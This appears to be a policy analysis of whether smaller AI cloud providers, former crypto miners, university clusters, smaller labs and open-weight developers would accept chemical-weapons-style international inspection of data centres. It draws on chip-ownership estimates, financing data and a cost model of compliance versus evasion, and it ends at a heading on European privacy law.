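# Would smaller AI cloud providers, smaller labs and open-weight developers accept industry inspection?

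## How chemical-style inspection works and who the smaller AI operators are

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is a treaty with 193 member states, in force since 1997, that bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Many weapon ingredients are also used in farming, medicine and manufacturing, so the inspectors visit commercial plants as well as military sites.

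Several researchers want similar on-site inspections of the data centres that hold AI chips. AMC Insights (2026), for example, proposes a new inspectorate modelled on the OPCW, especially on how it involves industry. The largest AI companies have compliance staff and a modest number of very large, well-known sites. It is less clear what would happen to smaller operators: specialised cloud companies, former crypto miners, university computing clusters, smaller labs, and developers who publish their models for anyone to download.

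### The chemical procedure and its AI counterparts

The treaty sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules, roughly by how much legitimate commerce uses them. Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses. Schedule 3 contains former weapons and weapon ingredients that industry makes in bulk. A fourth class, "unscheduled discrete organic chemicals", covers almost any carbon compound, which brings most of the ordinary chemical industry under the treaty. The table takes its size thresholds from the *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*, published by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which escorts inspectors. Its notice periods and visit lengths come from *Inspections*, Singapore Customs' guidance for local firms.

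| Class | Inspectors may visit above (per year) | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 grams in total | 24 hours | no fixed limit |
| Schedule 2 | 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Chemical sites must declare their production at one threshold and admit inspectors at another. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) requires a site to declare itself if it made more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals in the previous year. A site must also declare if one of its plants made more than 30 tonnes of a single such chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements common in nerve agents. Inspectors may visit this second kind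 of site only if a plant made more than 200 tonnes of such a chemical. A small factory that makes 50 tonnes of a fluorine compound and nothing else must therefore file a declaration each year but is not subject to routine inspection. In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 5,502 declarable sites, of which 5,072 were open to inspection.

The unscheduled class of chemical plants is the closest match to a commercial AI data centre. Inspectors visit these plants because the equipment could make something dangerous, whatever it makes now, and the same is true of a hall of AI chips. It is less obvious what measure would replace tonnes. A threshold could count the chips at a site, in H100-equivalents (one unit is the output of one Nvidia H100 chip), or it could count training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A chip threshold would apply to whoever runs the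 building, while a compute threshold would apply to whoever trains the model, who may be a tenant and may spread one run over several buildings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), like some other papers, treats chips as the counterpart of chemical precursors, but it cautions that every such analogy has significant limitations. One is that the same chip works equally well for weather forecasting and for a prohibited training run, so an AI "schedule" would have to classify the runs.

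Companies send their declarations to a national authority, which passes them on to the OPCW in The Hague. In Britain that authority deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), and the legal duty covers universities and individuals as well as companies. The duty comes from a domestic statute because a treaty binds states. An AI inspectorate would need the same kind of national law. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, published by Tech Policy Press, points out that the OPCW today cannot compel a private company in San Francisco to hand over its model evaluations.

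The declaration for an unscheduled plant is short. It lists the site's name, operator and address, its main activities, the approximate number of plants, and output in broad bands such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. An AI version might list the address, the operator, the number of chips in bands and the general type of work. The chemical form for these plants has no entry for who bought the product, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud providers keep usage logs tied to know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is before the provider rents out any chips. That is a much heavier demand than a chip count for a company whose whole business is renting.

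The OPCW then draws sites at random, with weights for geography and for each plant's characteristics. Its budget sets the total number of industry inspections, which was 200 in 2024 and is set at 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027 in its latest two-year programme (OPCW, 2025). No unscheduled site can be inspected more than twice a year. For Schedule 3 and unscheduled sites together, a state receives at most three inspections a year plus 5% of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20, which applies to states with 340 or more declared sites. The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) describes how a relevance score makes some plants more likely to be drawn. The highest-scoring sites made up 22% of the inspectable unscheduled plants in 2022 and received 40% of the planned visits, so most planned visits were to plants of medium or low relevance.

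AI proposals differ on whether inspections should reach this far. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would limit inspections to the largest clusters, partly to protect trade secrets, and AMC Insights would send routine visits to "top-tier facilities". Under either design, most smaller operators would not face routine inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would cover smaller data centres too. Its signatories would move AI chips into declared, monitored sites, and for smaller data centres the treaty's technical body would coordinate oversight of each country's own effort.

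A visit to an unscheduled plant starts with at least five days' notice. In the United States, the State Department notifies the company, and the Bureau of Industry and Security asks whether it consents. If it refuses, the Bureau seeks an administrative warrant. Company staff give a briefing of up to three hours, and the inspectors then tour the site by car, walk through the relevant plants and spot-check records such as production logs and utility reports. US officials escort them throughout. The inspectors may take samples, but did so at only six industry visits in 2024. Before leaving, they draft preliminary findings, which the US team reviews with the company. The final report, which gives no pass or fail grade, follows about two weeks after the inspectors return. Singapore Customs describes such visits as cooperative and "not investigative".

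Much of this carries over easily. Inspectors could count racks, compare the count with chip purchase records, and check the electricity bill. But chips keep no trace of a finished training run comparable to the residues inspectors can sample in a chemical reactor, and five days is ample time to stop a job and delete its files. AI proposals therefore rely on records that build up between visits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes reporting by the chips themselves, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests tamper-evident cameras.

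Protecting trade secrets during an inspection is harder for cloud companies than for chemical ones. A chemical firm may shroud equipment, log off computers, black out unrelated parts of documents and route inspectors around sensitive areas, but the firm itself must identify what is confidential. A cloud provider may not know everything it would have to protect, because most of the secrets in a rented data centre belong to the tenants. These include their model weights, their training data and sometimes the fact that they are customers.

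It may be unclear who operates a site. For chemical plants, the operator is whoever has operational control, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Lessons learned from industry inspections* explains that this need not be the owner. It is probably whoever is responsible for budget, profits and production planning. In an AI data centre, one company may own the building, another the chips, and a third may decide what runs on them.

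The inspections described so far are routine visits to declared sites, with no suspicion of wrongdoing. The treaty also lets any member state request a challenge inspection at any location in another member state, declared or undeclared, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies notes. Blocking one takes a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council, according to Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirmed that no state had requested one since 1997. Some AI proposals try to get around governments' reluctance to accuse one another. AMC Insights proposes that unusual computing activity trigger a challenge automatically, and under If Anyone Builds It's *Article X*, part of another draft treaty, the inspecting agency could act on credible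 information of its own. Challenge inspections are the kind that matter for an operator hiding an undeclared cluster, and the chemical treaty offers no experience of them.

### Who the smaller operators are

The comparison group is the hyperscalers, the largest owners of cloud and computing capacity: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. A neocloud is a newer company that mainly rents out AI chips. Becher (2025), in *AI's Insatiable Compute Demand Has Sparked a Neocloud Gold Rush*, counted more than 100 of them worldwide, with about ten gaining serious traction in the United States. CoreWeave and Lambda were the leaders, and Amsterdam-based Nebius was among the newcomers. Many neoclouds, including CoreWeave, began in crypto mining. Other miners entered the AI business later. IREN, a Bitcoin miner founded in Australia, bought Nvidia chips and rents them out. Core Scientific, an American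 miner, leases powered buildings to CoreWeave, which installs its own chips there.

Universities run clusters for their own researchers. Princeton bought 300 H100s for work on language models, and the University of Bristol hosts Isambard-AI, a British government-funded machine with more than 5,000 Nvidia chips. Smaller labs train their own models with far less money and computing power than the leading labs. Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses, has relied largely on rented capacity.

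Open-weight developers publish a model's trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. EleutherAI, which started as a volunteer collective, trained its GPT-NeoX-20B model in 2022 on chips that CoreWeave supplied. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, by contrast, has trained models on a cluster that its parent company built.

| Group | Chips | What an inspector could visit |
|---|---|---|
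| Neocloud | owns most of them, often in a leased building | the data hall and the customer logs |
| Former crypto miner | owns them, or only houses someone else's | the building, and the chips if it owns them |
| University cluster | usually owns or hosts them | a machine room, often a small one |
| Smaller lab | mostly rents | an office; the technical records sit with the provider |
| Open-weight developer | varies widely | sometimes a cluster, sometimes only a website |

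Inspecting a developer that rents its computing power therefore means inspecting its cloud providers. Becher reports that Hugging Face, best known for hosting open models, runs its experiments on several outside clouds. To reconstruct that work, an inspector would need logs from every provider. If a developer has published its model weights and other people hold copies, inspecting the developer cannot recover them.

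### Four possible outcomes

Evasion is one of four positions an operator can end up in when it faces an inspection rule. An evader is covered by the rule but hides from it, for example by leaving a cluster off its declaration or renting through a front company. The sign of evasion is a mismatch between the declaration and an independent record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists several such records, including data-centre suppliers' documents and satellite or infrared images. Because successful evaders aren't detected, any count of evaders is a minimum.

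An operator resists when it objects openly. Resistance is the easiest outcome to observe because refused consent, warrants, lawsuits and lobbying appear in public records. The amount of resistance can mislead, though, since a company may lobby hard against a rule and then comply with it. An operator is absorbed when it declares its site and admits inspectors, which leaves a filed declaration and an inspection report. "Absorbed" here does not imply a takeover by a larger firm.

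Exempt operators are too small for the rule to cover. They appear in no register, but someone with outside data on their size can confirm that they are exempt. Near the threshold, exemption is harder to tell from evasion. If many clusters were just under it, some owners would probably have split or shrunk them on purpose. The chemical rules limit this by counting together everything one operator controls at a site, but a company can still build a second site elsewhere. A firm can also be absorbed for declarations but exempt from inspections, like the small fluorine factory.

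### Why a few holdouts could matter

If nine in ten chemical plants accept inspection, the tenth cannot easily take over the others' production, which depends on reactors, permits and feedstock. Computing work is easier to move, because a training job consists of code and data that a customer can copy to any provider with enough suitable chips. Becher writes that neocloud customers can start large jobs within minutes. An uninspected provider could therefore attract the customers that inspectors most want to see, even with a tiny share of the market.

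By rough arithmetic, a holdout with about 2,900 H100 chips could, in 100 days, train a general-purpose model that EU law presumes to carry systemic risk. That presumption applies at 10<sup>25</sup> training operations. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at a precision common in training, and a large run might achieve 40% of that, so the run would need 2.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> chip-seconds, or about 290,000 chip-days. A run ten times larger would need 29,000 chips on the same schedule, and far fewer places could host it.

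Neoclouds often sell capacity through long contracts, which would slow this movement. Customers with nothing to hide also have little reason to leave unless inspection raises prices or exposes their secrets. Governments could also punish holdouts. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests that serious or repeat violators could lose access to computing power under the regime's control. This threat would be stronger against renters than against operators that already own their chips.

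### What kinds of evidence exist

Nobody has yet run a CWC-style inspection regime for AI, so there is no record of smaller operators accepting or refusing one. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judges that checks on AI work in data centres could be possible within a few years, given serious effort. That judgement is about the technology, so it is little evidence of whether smaller operators would accept such checks.

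The evidence on whether these operators would accept inspection is indirect. Ownership data show which operators hold enough chips to matter, and cost models and treaty drafts indicate what inspection would require of them, under their authors' assumptions. The chemical industry has the only long record of small private firms under international inspection, although those firms make physical goods and seldom hold their customers' secrets. Evidence closer to AI comes from field tests of smaller suppliers and from how cloud companies and developers behave under existing rules. Operators have also stated objections, but objecting is easy, and they may resist less than their statements suggest. Documented concealment is stronger evidence that evasion happens, but it covers only evasion that was detected.

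## How much computing power smaller operators hold and whom they depend on

Most of the world's AI chips belong to companies that no inspectorate would overlook. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The other 29% includes every smaller operator that owns its chips, but also several much larger companies, among them xAI, the AI developer that Elon Musk's SpaceX now owns.

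### How Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips

Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they buy. Epoch AI therefore estimates how many chips each maker has delivered, using revenue reports, average prices and occasional disclosures, and then divides them among owners. Nvidia made most of the chips, and it regularly tells investors that the largest cloud companies bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half among those companies using analysts' estimates (Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024, for example) and checks the result against each company's capital spending. It counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves as theirs, and all of Huawei's as Chinese. The rest go into a category called "Other".

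The estimate for CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, is better supported than most. CoreWeave published its chip count for 2024 and its electrical capacity for each quarter of 2025. Epoch AI converted the megawatts into chips and estimated about 852,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 811,000 to 866,000. This includes chips that don't yet have a powered building. At typical rental prices, the running chips would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

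"Other" is the least certain category because errors in the rest of the estimate end up in it. If the hyperscalers' true share were 68%, the remaining owners would hold about 600,000 more H100-equivalents than these figures imply. H100-equivalents are also a rough unit because they compare chips by peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, and chips with the same rating can perform differently on real work. Epoch AI counts rented chips as the cloud company's, so a smaller lab that rents all its chips has none in these data. The data end in December 2025, and the world total tripled during that year.

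### The other 29%

The 29% share comes to about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, based on the world total of about 20 million sold by the end of 2025 in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). An earlier Epoch AI total of more than 15 million, which The Decoder reported in January 2026 in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, would make it about 4.4 million. The later total fits the ownership shares better, since Google's roughly 5 million is a quarter of it. Some of the chips sold were still in transit or in storage. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running.

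The table divides the 20 million using Epoch AI's separate estimates for each owner.

| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 14.2 million | 71% |
| Chinese companies, through legal sales | about 1 million | just over 5% |
| CoreWeave | 852,000 | 4% |
| xAI | 550,000 | 3% |
| Tesla (September 2025) | 120,000 | under 1% |
| Everyone else | about 3.2 million | 16% |

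The Chinese row comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which does not break it down by company, so the row combines very large technology groups with smaller labs such as DeepSeek.

The last row, calculated by subtraction, includes most of the smaller operators and probably overstates how much computing power they hold. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, mostly through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies. Nvidia recorded those chips as sales to other buyers, so they are probably counted in this row. Without them, the row would total between 1.6 and 2.9 million H100-equivalents.

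Epoch AI thinks neoclouds may own most of the remaining computing power. Other owners include companies that buy chips for their own use and scientific institutions such as the US national laboratories. State-backed projects overlap heavily with the neoclouds. Nvidia attributes about 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue to "sovereign AI", its term for projects that build up a country's own AI capacity, and names Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main sources. Governments promote these projects, but companies mostly own them. If revenue is a fair guide to chips, the projects hold more than a million H100-equivalents. The governments that sponsor them could ask the owners to accept inspectors.

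Universities hold little by comparison. A hundred clusters the size of Princeton's 300 H100s would contain 30,000 chips, about 1% of the number in the last row. The big public machines are usually national facilities, even when a university hosts them. Bristol, for example, hosts Isambard-AI, which has about 5,000 chips. The largest public machine in Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) is Germany's JUPITER, with 23,536 chips.

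### How many sites an inspectorate would face

Epoch AI does not estimate where these chips are or how many buildings they fill. The next table shows how many sites the 3.2 million H100-equivalents would fill if they were all in clusters of the same size. The third column assumes 200 inspections a year, the OPCW's industry total for 2024. The last column shows how long one such cluster would take to perform 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, the EU's systemic-risk level, using the same assumptions as the earlier estimate of 290,000 chip-days.

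| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Sites | Time to visit each site once | Time to train to 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32,000 | 160 years | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 3,200 | 16 years | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 320 | 19 months | 29 days |

Clusters vary in size, and the smallest would make up most of the sites. Suppose that half of the computing power sat in clusters of 10,000 chips, two-fifths in clusters of 1,000 and one-tenth in clusters of 100. That would make 4,640 sites, close to the 5,072 chemical plants open to OPCW inspection. Exempting the 3,200 clusters of 100 chips would leave 1,440 sites with 90% of the computing power. A single 100-chip cluster is also poorly suited to training a large model, though an evader could link several. This arithmetic favours an inspection threshold nearer 1,000 chips than 100.

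The clusters Air Street Press lists by name are mostly the larger ones. As of July 2026 they included 24,000 chips at the American neocloud Voltage Park, 10,000 at Deutsche Telekom in Munich, 4,000 at South Korea's Naver Cloud and 1,024 at India's E2E Networks. The French lab Mistral, which has published the weights of many of its models, had just brought a 13,800-chip cluster into service. A smaller lab with a cluster that size is itself a data-centre operator, with a site that an inspector could visit.

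CoreWeave's sites are larger still. CoreWeave (2026) reported 51 active data centres with more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in its second-quarter summary, or about 29 megawatts each. The average site would hold about 25,000 H100-equivalents at Epoch AI's ratio for a large new site in Texas, which is 864 per megawatt. Visits to all 51 sites would cover many times the computing power that Voltage Park, Deutsche Telekom, Naver and E2E hold.

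Public lists would be a poor basis for a register of sites. Air Street Press tracks 460,904 installed H100-generation chips, while Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million in 2024 alone. Air Street Press attributes the gap partly to the fact that official rankings give exact counts for national machines, while private fleets are larger but harder to observe. An inspectorate would need declarations from operators or sales records from Nvidia and the server makers.

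The site table uses Epoch AI's ownership figures, which are also a year old. Epoch AI expected the world total to grow about threefold again in 2026. If the smaller owners kept their share, the 3.2 million would now be nearly 10 million, though much of the growth has probably gone into bigger clusters rather than more clusters.

### Counting the companies

The number of operators matters as well as the number of sites, since each operator would need a contact person, a declaration and possibly a lawyer. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (2025), a ranking by a chip-industry research firm, tracked 209 providers of rented AI chips in November 2025, up from 124 in October 2024. The directory viabandwidth (2026) listed 588 in July 2026 but found network evidence that they ran their own machines for only 157. The others presumably include many resellers. If so, an inspectorate that wrote to every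 company advertising AI chips would contact hundreds that have no machines to inspect.

Most of these companies are tiny. SemiAnalysis rated 84 providers, including the hyperscalers' clouds, and estimated that together they hold 95% of the market by volume, leaving 5% for the other 125 providers (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025). CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined, which would mean those 15 average fewer than about 57,000 H100-equivalents each.

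Former crypto miners have entered this market both as chip owners and as landlords. IREN, a Bitcoin miner that now rents out chips, has the largest order in Air Street Press's index from a company with a significant mining background. The order is for 50,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which had been announced but not yet installed in July 2026. By Epoch AI's figures for the Texas site, each chip of that generation has the computing power of roughly 2.5 H100s, so the order comes to about 125,000 H100-equivalents. That is as much as Tesla reported for all its AI training, and no plausible inspection threshold would exempt it.

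The ownership data leave out cryptocurrency miners that act as landlords, as Core Scientific does for CoreWeave. Measured AI's *Neoclouds*, a newsletter analysis, describes three layers in which landlords own the power supply, neoclouds hold the lease and customers guarantee the rent. Inspectors would need the landlord's permission to enter the site and the neocloud's permission to open the racks. CoreWeave does not fit neatly into one layer, since it holds 20% of a joint venture that is building a data centre in New Jersey, manages the construction, and will lease the finished building for 15 years.

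### Customers, lenders and Nvidia

Neoclouds own a modest share of the world's chips, and the largest AI companies use much of that share. In its filing for the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave (2026) disclosed that one customer provided 45% of its revenue and another provided 20%. A year earlier, a single customer had provided 72%. Committed contracts accounted for 98% of revenue in the 2026 quarter. OpenAI has agreed to pay CoreWeave up to about $6.5 billion by May 2031 under one order, and Meta initially committed about $21 billion under another, which runs to 2032.

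Other neoclouds show the same pattern, although the evidence for them is thinner. According to Air Street Press, the British neocloud Nscale has committed to supply Microsoft with 200,000 chips. *The 2025–2026 Enterprise Era*, an online guide to the industry, values Nebius's contract with Microsoft at more than $17 billion. TeleGeography's *The Hyperscaler AI Arms Race* lists Microsoft and Google among the biggest customers of the specialist providers. Epoch AI says Microsoft rents some of this capacity to its own customers. The neocloud may then not know whose work is running on its chips, and its customer log would list only Microsoft.

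The leading labs in turn depend on neoclouds for some of their computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, nearly all of them rented, mainly from hyperscalers. OpenAI has also rented from CoreWeave, a neocloud, for some time, and Anthropic added it as a supplier in April 2026. A rule requiring the leading labs to open every site where they train would therefore bring inspectors into some neoclouds, even if it didn't mention them.

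Lenders are the second group these companies depend on. CoreWeave owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September 2026 and paid $846 million in interest that quarter, against operating income of $207 million, as Dina (2026) reported in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*. Some of its borrowing is secured on payments that customers have promised. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *What Is the Point of the Neoclouds?*, found lenders charging 9.12% on a loan of this kind. A lender with such security cares a great deal about anything that might make the customer leave or stop paying.

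Nvidia is the neoclouds' main supplier and also one of their investors. It bought 22.9 million CoreWeave shares for $2 billion in January 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The investment newsletter I/O Fund says Nvidia also provides financial backstops to the sector, but it uses this to argue against the shares and is a weak source for the terms.

### Who could make inspection a condition of business

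A large customer could write inspection into its next contract. It would have most power over a company like CoreWeave, which would struggle to replace a customer worth 45% of its revenue. Existing contracts would slow this down. At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave had $98.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, and it expected to deliver about a quarter of that more than four years later. Customers also have their own secrets to protect from inspectors.

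Lenders might have an easier way to press neoclouds to accept inspection. Loan agreements commonly require borrowers to obey the law, so a neocloud that refused inspection could risk default once inspection became a legal duty. Before then, a lender would have little reason to demand inspections that might unsettle the customers whose payments secure the loan.

Nvidia could refuse to sell to operators that turned inspectors away, and it has the widest reach because it supplies nearly every neocloud, large or small. But refusing would go against its commercial interest. About half of its data-centre revenue comes from hyperscalers, some of which are building chips to replace Nvidia's, so it benefits when independent buyers do well. A government could override that interest by making inspection a condition of sale or export.

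As reported, none of the deals described here requires government or international inspection. CoreWeave mentions no such requirement when discussing its major customers, need for capital and data centres, though a summary of business risks might not list every audit right in a contract. Some customers do ask for private security audits, but these serve a different purpose.

Those passages present regulation mainly as a threat to construction and demand. CoreWeave warns that public concern about electricity and water use could lead to restrictive rules on building data centres. It also lists changes in the laws that apply to its top customers as a risk to its own revenue. This second warning is more relevant to inspection, because it suggests that a rule imposed on OpenAI or Meta would affect CoreWeave almost as directly as one imposed on CoreWeave itself.

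This dependence is strongest among operators that an inspectorate could easily find anyway. A provider with 300 second-hand chips, no bank loan and a few dozen small customers has no large partner to please. Losing access to new Nvidia chips would hurt it only when it next wanted to expand. University clusters are in between, since their public funders could attach conditions to grants.

### The financing squeeze of late 2026

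In October 2026 Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from sources other than AI data centres. He said the "200+ neoclouds" faced "guppy-level death and consolidation" (Woollacott, 2026, *Neocloud market set for brutal consolidation, Elon Musk warns*). Musk is an interested party, because SpaceX competes with neoclouds by renting out computing power, including to Anthropic, and had just raised $40 billion for Nvidia chips.

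Other evidence supports a milder version of the claim. Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) describes how Nebius took a 364-day bridge loan from Citi while the market for riskier bonds was waiting for the US midterm elections to pass. CoreWeave told analysts in November that it did not intend to issue more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 at current yields. Dina reports that it was preparing a loan backed by customer contracts at 7% to 7.5%, about half of what its junk bonds paid. CoreWeave could still borrow, but its rate depended heavily on whether a big customer's contracts backed the debt. Few of the smaller neoclouds have contracts with customers like Meta or OpenAI to offer as security.

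Customers are also starting to finance the providers they buy from. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the three months after its November results. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) treats customers as the company's second source of finance, alongside its lenders. A customer that pays for a data center in advance can ask for more in return, which could include the right to inspect it or to keep inspectors out.

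The squeeze comes from the gap between paying for chips and collecting rent on them, not from weak demand. CoreWeave's chief executive called near-term capacity "effectively sold out" in August, as Gerut (2026) reported in *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*, and its third-quarter revenue was 168% higher than a year before. In *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, Feeley (2026) argues that the chips pledged against loans lose value faster than the borrowers repay, and cites a 57% fall in short-term H100 rental prices between late 2023 and October 2025. Prices then recovered, and Measured AI reports that one-year rental rates rose about 36% between May 2025 and May 2026, which weakens Feeley's argument, particularly about older chips.

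Feeley expects companies with investment-grade credit ratings to buy the failing neoclouds' sites at a discount. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* raises the question of how many young providers the market and Nvidia can support. Synergy Research Group's *Neoclouds Currently Growing by Over 200% per Year* projects that neocloud revenue will rise from just over $23 billion a year to almost $180 billion in 2030. These forecasts are compatible, because revenue can grow quickly while the number of companies falls. Synergy also counts OpenAI as a neocloud, so its total overstates the revenue of smaller firms.

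Consolidation would reduce the number of operators much faster than the number of sites. If all 125 providers that SemiAnalysis tracked but did not rate closed or sold up, the list would shrink by 60%, but only about 5% of the rental market would change hands. An inspectorate would have fewer firms to train and fewer sets of records to reconcile. The remaining data halls would more often belong to companies with compliance staff, which are more likely to absorb the work of inspection.

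Neocloud failures could also scatter chips among new owners. Feeley expects a failed neocloud's lasting value to be in its powered sites and grid connections, with its chips priced like ordinary inventory. Small companies, universities and firms abroad might buy the discounted chips, and an inspectorate that relied on Nvidia's original sales records would lose track of those chips unless it also recorded resales. Struggling providers also have less money for record-keeping and more reason to accept customers without asking who they are. Inspection may therefore be harder while companies are failing than in the crowded market before or the concentrated one after.

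## What cost models and treaty drafts predict for small operators

An operator that struggles to pay its lenders will look closely at the cost of inspection, which nobody has measured for AI. A simple model can still show which operators would find compliance hardest and which rule changes would matter most to them.

### A model of the decision

An operator complies when the cost of compliance (C) is less than the expected penalty (pF) plus the business it would lose by staying outside the inspection scheme (B), or C < pF + B.

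| Quantity | What it covers | Effect of an increase |
|---|---|---|
| C, yearly cost of compliance | staff, records, time spent on visits, and customers who leave to avoid inspectors | fewer operators are absorbed; more evade or resist |
| p, yearly chance of detection | how likely it is that someone finds a hidden cluster or a false declaration | less evasion |
| F, penalty | fines, loss of chips, prison for managers | less evasion and less resistance |
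| B, business lost by staying outside | customers, lenders and suppliers who deal only with inspected operators | less resistance, and a little less evasion |
| Threshold | the size at which the rule begins to apply | more operators are exempt |

B is negative if enough customers want to avoid inspectors. A provider then gains business by refusing inspection, and its only reason to comply is the penalty.

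An operator that rejects inspection can refuse openly or evade, and the inequality does not predict which it will choose. An open refuser is certain to lose B, because its customers and lenders know it refused. An evader loses B only if caught, so its expected cost is p(F + B) plus the cost of hiding. Pressure from customers, lenders or Nvidia therefore works better against open refusal than against evasion. Without better detection, such pressure could turn some refusers into evaders.

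### What compliance costs at different sizes

A provider that rents out 1,000 GPUs (AI chips) at $3 an hour and keeps them busy 70% of the time has yearly revenue of about $18.4 million (1,000 × $3 × 8,760 hours × 0.7). Suppose inspection requires it to spend $400,000 a year on compliance staff, enough for two or three people. The next table applies the same cost to providers of other sizes, and its last column assumes a cheaper arrangement costing $100,000.

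| Chips | Yearly revenue | $400,000 as a share | $100,000 as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.8 million | 22% | 5.4% |
| 1,000 | $18.4 million | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | $184 million | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 100,000 | $1.84 billion | 0.02% | 0.005% |

The gap is probably narrower in practice, because a provider with 100,000 chips has more sites and would need more staff. But even with ten times the staff, it would spend only 0.2% of its revenue on them, a tenth of the small provider's share. If the 1,000-chip provider keeps 10% of its revenue as operating profit, compliance would take more than a fifth of that profit. At a rental price of $2 an hour, its compliance staff would cost 3.3% of revenue.

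Providers could get the cheaper arrangement by sharing auditors. Twenty providers of this size could split the cost of a $1 million team, paying $50,000 each, and each could spend another $50,000 on half of one employee's time. The providers would need a good deal of trust in the auditors, who would see the records of 20 competitors.

Simpler forms would not reduce costs much, because most of the cost lies elsewhere. If an AI declaration were as short as the one for an unscheduled chemical plant, an engineer could complete it in a week, for about $5,000. Visits would also be cheap on average. With 200 inspections a year across the 4,640 sites in the earlier illustration, each site would be visited about once every 23 years, so even a $100,000 visit would average about $4,300 a year. The cost of such visits has been measured at chemical plants but not at data centres.

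Most of the $400,000 would therefore go on continuous work, such as checking customers and keeping usage logs. Providers already do part of this. According to Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) in *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study led from Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI, providers collect billing information and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. They think this is probably enough to estimate how much computing a job has used and whether it is a large training run. Providers cannot currently confirm finer details, such as what data a customer trained on, without access to the customer's code and data. A rule that required only billing data would thus be much cheaper for a small provider than one that required inspecting a customer's code and data.

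Losing customers could cost more than hiring compliance staff. If inspection drove away one tenant worth 5% of revenue, the 1,000-chip provider would lose $920,000 a year, more than twice its compliance payroll. Losing one tenant would barely affect a hyperscaler with thousands.

The same provider can illustrate the choice between hiding and complying. Assume that the penalty is $2 million, that hiding costs $100,000 a year, and that customers worth $920,000 a year insist on an inspected supplier. Openly refusing inspection would cost the provider more than the $400,000 it would pay to comply, even without a fine. But if it hides and has a 5% chance of being caught, paying the penalty and losing those customers, its expected cost is $246,000, which is less than the cost of complying. It would comply if the chance of detection rose above about 10%, or if shared auditors cut the cost of compliance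 to $100,000. All of these inputs are assumptions, and a real provider would have to guess most of them too.

Larger fines are a less reliable remedy for small firms. Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarises a 2025 Senate bill on testing advanced AI that would fine developers at least $1 million for each day of non-compliance. The bill is aimed at developers of very large models, but the amount is useful for scale. It is 20 times the daily revenue of a provider with 1,000 chips, which earns about $50,000 a day, but only a fifth of the daily revenue of a provider with 100,000 chips. Because a company can't pay more than it owns, raising the likely fine above the company's value adds no deterrence, and fines do little to deter a provider that is already close to bankruptcy. Prison terms do not have this limit, because they punish individuals rather than the company.

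### Evidence from European privacy law

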